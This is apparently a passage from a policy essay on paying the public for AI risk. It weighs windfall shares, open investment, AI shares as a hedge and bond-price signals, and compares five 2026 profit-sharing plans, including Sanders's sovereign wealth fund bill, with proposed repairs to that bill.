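| A disaster ruins the developer | Sellers still have what they saved or bought | Nothing |
| Extinction | Sellers had the use of the money first | Nothing, except any earlier dividends |

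A locked stake is much the same as a windfall share. A member who can't sell or borrow against the stake has no more to spend, though it may look more valuable because the fund can publish a rising balance every year. To give members money they can spend, a fund could sell some shares each year and hand out the cash.

The stake is small even if people can sell it. If each of the two periods in the earlier calculation lasts 20 years, $12.50 compensates someone who consumes $2,000 a year for a risk of about 1 in 19,000, and someone who consumes $40,000 a year for a risk of about 1 in 380,000. A tenth of a developer's shares would be enough compensation only if the developer were worth far more or imposed a tiny risk.

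People who sell their shares also give up their part of the windfall, and the poorest have the most reason to sell early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which a household's later share of the gains depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. There, a family that sells its shares to buy food could fall permanently behind. Some of Soares's readers worried that clever buyers or persuasive AI systems would talk people into selling for far too little.

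A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also take away the upfront payment. It would be better to let people sell half of their shares at any time and keep the other half in a fund. They could spend the money from the first half while the danger lasted, and live on the second half if AI succeeded and took their jobs. The fund could also sell shares for people without a brokerage account, since opening one might cost more than $12.50. It could spread these sales over months so that billions of people selling at once didn't push the price down.

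### Open Global Investment

Shares only help people who are allowed to own them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that investors everywhere should be able to buy into the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could transform the economy and do much of the work people now do. Governments would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. One version has a single company with several classes of share. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, while shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI.

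In the introduction to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or something that the status quo partly resembles, and says that he isn't proposing it with great conviction. The model is a plan for governing AI companies and isn't designed to compensate anyone for risk.

That limits what it can do for the girl in Azerbaijan, because if she pays $12.50 for a share worth $12.50, she is no richer and nobody has paid her for the danger. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. Shares from a charity would help her, but the developer would still owe her for the risk. It would pay some of that debt only if it gave her the shares itself.

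The proposal looks better when compared with a project that one country owns. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale of inequality where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. If the United States nationalised AGI development and gave all its citizens equal stakes, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would own nothing. If every person in the world were given equal shares, it would be 0.

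Open investment could also make such a gift worth more. A share that people anywhere can buy should be easier to sell, and its price depends on buyers' trust that no government will confiscate the company once it becomes enormously profitable. To prevent this, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and even cryptographic keys that would let a large group of foreign governments jointly switch those data centres off. A windfall share needs similar protection, but its holders might not learn that the protection had failed until the payments didn't arrive. Shareholders would see the price fall sooner, and some could sell.

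Bostrom considers whether wide ownership matters if AI succeeds on an astronomical scale. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. But he doubts this prospect would seem real enough to comfort people while they waited, and thinks a "more legible equity position" might reassure them more. A saleable share also suits people who want to be paid for a danger they face now, because they can sell it and spend the money before the outcome is known.

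### AI shares as a hedge

A person can also hold AI shares as a *hedge*, an asset that gains value when its owner loses elsewhere. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this for a household that lives partly on wages. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and preface, and AI agents produced most of the paper.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. When one happens, total consumption in the economy rises by half, but the household's share of it is halved, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' portion of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends become 3.2 times as large. The household is willing to pay extra for AI shares because they pay well just when it has become poorer.

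If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If a singularity also has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, these multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0. AI shares lose more of their value because they are a hedge against a singularity, and the hedge pays only if people survive. *Prompts-to-Paper*, a summary of Chen's 2025 draft, reports a similar finding from a simpler model, in which technology shares partly protect people whose skills AI makes less valuable.

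The protection is partial because the household can't buy shares in every firm that would profit from its loss. Founders and early investors hold much of the equity, and some of the firms that will matter don't exist yet. Founders' shares given to the public would therefore be worth more to workers than their market price, since they would cover a risk that workers can't otherwise insure against.

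Chen finds that taxing the winners could serve the same purpose. Suppose total consumption grows tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its old share, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would raise the household to 3.5 times its old consumption, even if 27% of the money were lost to waste. When AI's success causes the loss, it also creates plenty to share, which is also why a windfall share suits displaced workers.

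The case for AI shares as a hedge concerns jobs and income. The shares would not protect people whom AI injures in a disaster that ruins its developers, because they would lose value at the same time. The paper also contains a result about households that would rather block AI than risk being displaced by it, but Chen warns in the preface that this result is incorrect as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction.

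### What market prices can show

A scheme that pays people partly in shares couldn't rely on bond prices to measure the danger from AI. Bond prices reflect how much people value money in the future. Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) that people who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt that they will be alive. Both beliefs should raise inflation-adjusted interest rates, so a high rate wouldn't show whether investors expected abundance or extinction.

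The evidence so far is confusing. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds, the interest rates investors earn on them, fell around major AI releases. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model, which its developer keeps private, and rose by about as much around the release of an open one, which anyone can download. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. Björkegren acknowledges that the release dates may have coincided with other news.

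Even in theory, it is unclear whether AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. If rates can move either way, they are not a sound basis for calculating what developers owe.

A developer's share price is an even worse measure of danger. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion if its AI succeeds and nothing if the AI kills everyone, which has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected value is $90 billion. If it drops some precautions, the risk doubles to 20%, but its profits after success rise by 30%, which would make it worth $130 billion. Its expected value is then $104 billion, so its shares could gain about 16% while everyone's chance of dying doubled.

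If a company's profits rose along with the risk it created, people who held a fixed number of shares would be better paid as the company became more dangerous, but only by accident. If the company raised the risk without raising its profits, their shares would lose value just when it owed them more. So the charge should be a sum of money based on independent estimates of the risk. The share price can then be used to calculate how many shares the developer must hand over to pay that sum.

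## Applying the tests to actual profit-sharing plans

Five proposals from 2026 show how real plans do on these tests:

- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June. It would give a public fund half the shares of the largest AI companies.
- OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay citizens out of the returns.
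- In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes insurance against lower wages and, if many jobs disappear for good, long-term income support that taxes would fund.
- President Trump said in June that the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies, as Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports.
- The British MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, suggests a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help AI companies to profit.

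| Plan | What triggers a payment | Who gets it | What they have if AI companies fail | Money before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A vote of Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value | People in the United States | Shares worth little or nothing | Only if Congress votes for it and the fund has cash |
| OpenAI's fund | Returns on its investments | US citizens | Its investments in other businesses | Possible, but undecided |
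| Amodei's proposals | Lower wages or lasting job loss | Mostly workers | Whatever the government can still raise in taxes | Yes, for workers who have already lost income |
| Trump's stake | Undecided | The American public | Shares worth little or nothing | Undecided |
| Byrne's fund | Gains that public assets helped to create | The British public | Probably very little | Undecided |

None of the plans clearly gives people shares they could sell. Amodei mentions "universal capital accounts" but doesn't describe how people could use them.

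### The reasons given for sharing

None of the five plans presents its payments as compensation for risk. Sanders's bill comes closest to describing a debt. Its findings call AI a public resource that gets its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, and say that a few "oligarchs" took this work without permission or compensation. The companies would therefore be paying for the work used to build AI, and would owe the same even if AI were perfectly safe.

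In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office argues that AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, and that Americans must be able to slow it down. But Sanders would deal with these dangers mainly through the votes that come with the shares, and use the money to share AI's gains.

OpenAI also addresses AI's risks separately from sharing its gains. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the company's warning that people "will be harmed" without effective measures against risks such as the loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI proposes safeguards and regulation to address those risks, and the wealth fund to let people share in growth.

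Amodei would have independent testers examine the most powerful models, and would let the government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The payments are for people who lose work, with one small exception. Amodei thinks AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. This compensates customers for the harm, since the amount depends on what they lose and the company owes it whether or not it makes a profit.

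*'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump's stated aim is to enrich the American people. Byrne wants to win public trust, because British workers and businesses might otherwise be slow to adopt AI. Byrne cites a poll in which only 7% of the British public expected society to share the benefits fairly. A promised share might make people want AI sooner, which is the purpose of Byrne's plan for ordinary business software but would be a worrying side effect if the AI were superintelligence.

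So all five plans fail the test of reason if they are offered as payment for the risk. This isn't a criticism, since they were designed for other purposes, but it means an AI company couldn't cite any of them to show that it had paid the girl in Azerbaijan for endangering her.

### What the Sanders bill would pay

The bill would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from powerful AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares until the public fund owned half of it. The requirement depends on sales rather than profits, so a company that lost money while racing to build superintelligence would still have to hand over shares, whereas under the Windfall Clause it could owe nothing in its most dangerous years. But a laboratory with no product and almost no sales would owe nothing under the bill, however dangerous the system it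 was building.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current share prices, and that a 5% dividend could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. By the acceptance condition, $1,030 a year would compensate an American who consumes $40,000 a year for about a 0.4% risk of death. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the danger at 5%, more than ten times as high.

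The $1,030 is far from certain, though. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress could spend it on schools, housing or health care, or not spend it at all. Payments also couldn't require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would probably have to come from the companies' dividends. Since the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. If they put all their revenue into new data centres instead, the fund could own trillions of dollars in shares and have almost nothing to hand out.

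If AI succeeds, a translator who loses their job to it gets the same dividend as everybody else. If AI succeeds but an accident poisons a town, the bill's broad spending rules would let Congress use some of the money to help the injured, though the injured would have no right to it. If humanity goes extinct, only people who received dividends beforehand will have got anything.

The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). An earlier Roll Call article (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, the president could veto it.

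### Smaller stakes and help for workers

The stake that OpenAI and the Trump administration have discussed is much smaller. *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans* (Miller, 2026) reports talks about a donation of 1% to 5% of the company's shares. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion. A 5% stake would then be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, each person would get $6.25 a year. In June, there was no legal mechanism for giving the public such a stake (Stan, 2026). According to Tech Times, Anthropic wasn't taking part.

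OpenAI's document doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from, and the company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Its head, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. Under that plan, OpenAI would give shares worth about $21 billion in the first year, or $62 per American. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years. As with Sanders's bill, the transfers would start before the company made large profits.

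Amodei's proposals would do much more for the translator. Wage insurance pays people the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. If the translator earned $50,000 and now earns $30,000, full cover would pay $20,000 a year, about 19 times as much as Sanders's dividend. Wage insurance would do nothing for a retired person injured in an AI accident. Amodei expects rapid growth to provide the tax revenue for long-term income support, which is reasonable if AI succeeds. In a disaster that wrecked the economy, that revenue would shrink just as more people needed help.

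Byrne's fund would also pay mainly when AI succeeds. An AI company would owe money for drawing on public contributions, such as an electricity grid connection, so the amount would depend on how much the company used and gained in Britain, not on how much danger it created there.

### When AI companies lose their value

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in the sense that the government would pay nothing for the shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But the fund would own half of those companies, so the public would bear half of any loss.

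If a disaster cut the price of AI shares by 80%, the fund would fall from $7 trillion to $1.4 trillion, and the yearly payment would fall from $1,030 to $206. The bill averages the fund's value over the months of the year, so if the crash came halfway through, that year's payment would be about $618, provided the fund had the cash. People whose homes the disaster had destroyed would get the same reduced payment as everyone else.

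The public would also help pay the damages when AI companies lose lawsuits. If a court ordered a company to pay its victims $100 billion, the value of its shares would fall by roughly that much, and the fund would bear half of the loss. The victims would still be better off, but part of their compensation would in effect come from everyone's dividend.

Futurism similarly objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts. The worry is fair, but OpenAI's fund would probably lose less in a bust than Sanders's, because it would also invest in other businesses. If half of it were in AI shares that lost 80%, and half in other shares that lost 30%, it would keep 45% of its value, compared with 20% for a fund that held only AI shares. It could still do badly after a disaster, because the other businesses OpenAI has in mind are ones that adopt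 AI, and a widespread fault in AI systems would hit them.

Norway's fund is a better model in this respect. It turns money from oil into shares in thousands of companies around the world (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). It now holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. If Norway had kept all its savings in oil companies, a collapse in the oil price would have reduced its savings and its income at the same time. Sanders's fund would be exposed to AI in much the same way.

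### People outside the paying country

According to the findings in Sanders's bill, the wealth from AI must benefit humanity because AI draws on humanity's knowledge. But the payments would go only to people in the United States, who are about 4% of humanity. They would exclude a novelist in Baku whose books helped to train an AI model, even though that novelist has as good a claim under the findings as one in Boston. They would also exclude the girl in her Azerbaijani village, who faces the same danger of extinction as a girl in Vermont.

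Fortune (2026) reports that other countries, including Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, are already planning AI-focused funds of their own. But a fund needs something to own, and the New Statesman points out that Britain doesn't have the domestic AI industry to even begin a debate like the American one. The Institute for the Future of Work calls Britain's position more hazardous than America's in *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026). Byrne's plan would get around the lack of a domestic industry by charging foreign companies for things Britain does have, such as electricity, data and sites for data centres. A poor country where nobody wants to build a data centre would have very little to charge for.

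Amodei writes mainly about American policy but also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share AI's benefits, for example by approving new medicines faster. Each country would keep control of its own affairs, so its people would depend on their own government for income support. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but people in countries that had not joined would face the danger without the same benefits.

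Dividing Sanders's $350 billion equally among eight billion people would give each of them about $44 a year. That would compensate somebody who consumes $2,000 a year for a risk of death of about 0.4%, roughly the same risk that $1,030 covers for the average American. For the average American, $44 would compensate for a risk of only about 1 in 5,500.

### What Americans think of a public stake

The bill's central idea is popular. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Half of them read that Sanders had proposed this, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had.

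When the proposal was attributed to an unnamed senator, 69% of respondents supported it, 21% strongly and 48% somewhat. When it was attributed to Sanders, 64% did. Among Republicans, support was 59% for the unnamed senator's proposal and 48% for Sanders's, according to Verasight's release, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for the whole sample but about 4 for each half, so the overall five-point gap could be chance.

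The question didn't mention danger, dividends or what the transfer might cost, and it had no "unsure" option. Verasight surveyed only people in the United States. The result shows that many Americans like the idea of owning part of the AI industry, but not that they would accept a stake as fair payment for the risk. In the same survey, 85% were at least somewhat concerned about AI systems that people could no longer control or shut down, and 81% thought the federal government should be able to block the release of a risky system. People who want a share of the gains may well want protection too.

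### Whether a stake buys protection from regulation

Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may support a public fund to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns AI shares loses money whenever it does something that lowers their price. If a new safety rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by $103. Opponents of the rule could use these losses to argue against it at the next election.

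With a 5% stake in OpenAI, the same fall in the share price would reduce each American's payment by about 63 cents, which gives people little reason to oppose a safety rule. But a small donation could still earn the company goodwill and leave it in control. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026), Salvaggio notes that OpenAI published its ideas while preparing to sell shares to the public. Gardels agrees that people should be wary of a technology company's motives, but thinks the ideas deserve to be taken seriously because politicians have offered so little. Gardels wants politicians to adapt the ideas to serve the public.

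Sanders's reply to this kind of worry is that the public would get power as well as money. Fortune (2026) quotes the senator as saying that Americans should be able to "stop what's bad" and also benefit financially. Several parts of the bill support that reply:

- A commission of seven people would cast the fund's votes and choose as many of each company's directors as its shares allowed.
- Those directors could put public safety ahead of profit without shareholders being able to sue them for it.
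- Commissioners couldn't own AI shares, or work for an AI company for five years after leaving.
- The fund couldn't rescue an AI company that was going bankrupt.

These rules make Zuckerman's objection weaker against Sanders's bill than against a donated stake that brings no control, but they don't remove the pressure from voters who want their $1,030. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. This sensibly guards against price-fixing, but it might also stop the commission from slowing all the leading developers at once. That would be a serious loss, because a developer in a race has little reason to slow down alone. A future version of the bill should allow coordination for safety.

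Business critics have different complaints. The American Action Forum argues that putting the government in the boardroom would distort companies' incentives and slow innovation. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* also mentions objections about property rights and lost investment. Investment could fall because an investor who bought 10% of a young AI company would own 5% once its sales passed $200 million, and so would offer about half as much for the stake. A company with sales just under that threshold would also have a strong reason not to grow.

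Supporters can answer the property objection by pointing to the bill's findings, since companies that used other people's work without paying are in a poor position to complain. They could also argue that slower development has some value if it makes AI safer, but that argument doesn't fit this bill very well, because the bill would take half of any AI company, whether it makes warehouse robots or is building superintelligence.

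### Four repairs and their costs

Congress could make Sanders's bill a better compensation scheme by changing what the fund does with its shares.

The fund could sell a tenth of its shares early and keep the $700 billion in safe assets outside the AI industry, as a reserve for people injured by AI. That is seven times one insurer's $100 billion estimate of the direct damage from an AI catastrophe, but only about 4% of what Covid cost the United States. Everyone's yearly dividend would fall by $103, and the fund's share of the votes in each company would fall from 50% to 45%, so it could no longer block a decision by itself.

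**Dividends that start now.** Congress could guarantee the 5% payment and let the fund sell shares whenever it was short of cash. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its remaining shares each year. After ten years, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30%, leaving less to share if AI succeeded later.

**A right to sell.** If the fund gave Americans half of its shares, each person would have about $10,300 in shares that they could sell immediately. This wouldn't increase the public's total stake, but people could spend the money while the danger lasted. Those who sold early would miss part of any windfall.

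**Payment across borders.** Equal payments to everyone alive would include the girl in Azerbaijan, but they would cut each American's payment from $1,030 to $44. Congress seems very unlikely to vote for this. Giving a tenth of the money to people outside the United States might be more realistic, but they would get less than $5 each.

| Version of the bill | Main cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As written | None | A possible dividend for Americans, with nothing set aside for the injured |
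| With a $700 billion reserve | $103 a year per American | Can pay for the harm after a moderate disaster |
| With guaranteed dividends | The stake falls to about 30% in ten years | Pays Americans something while the danger lasts |
| With a right to sell half the shares | The fund's votes fall to 25% | Gives Americans an upfront payment that covers a risk of about 0.2% |
| With equal payments worldwide | $986 a year per American | Reaches everyone at risk, but with very small sums |

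All four repairs would draw on the same $7 trillion. If a tenth went into the reserve and half went to everyone in the world as shares they could sell, each person's shares would be worth about $438. The remaining $2.8 trillion would pay each person $17.50 a year. The girl would have shares she could sell now and a fund to turn to if a disaster injured her, but Americans would get far less than Sanders has promised them.

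The fund would also keep only 20% of the votes in each company, which would undermine Sanders's plan to slow AI down. Congress could avoid that by splitting the fund's holding into voting shares and dividend-only shares, then selling or giving away the dividend-only shares.

Even with these changes, a careful company and a reckless one would each hand over half their shares. To make the stake a payment for risk, Congress would have to add a risk-based charge like the one described earlier, which companies could pay in shares.
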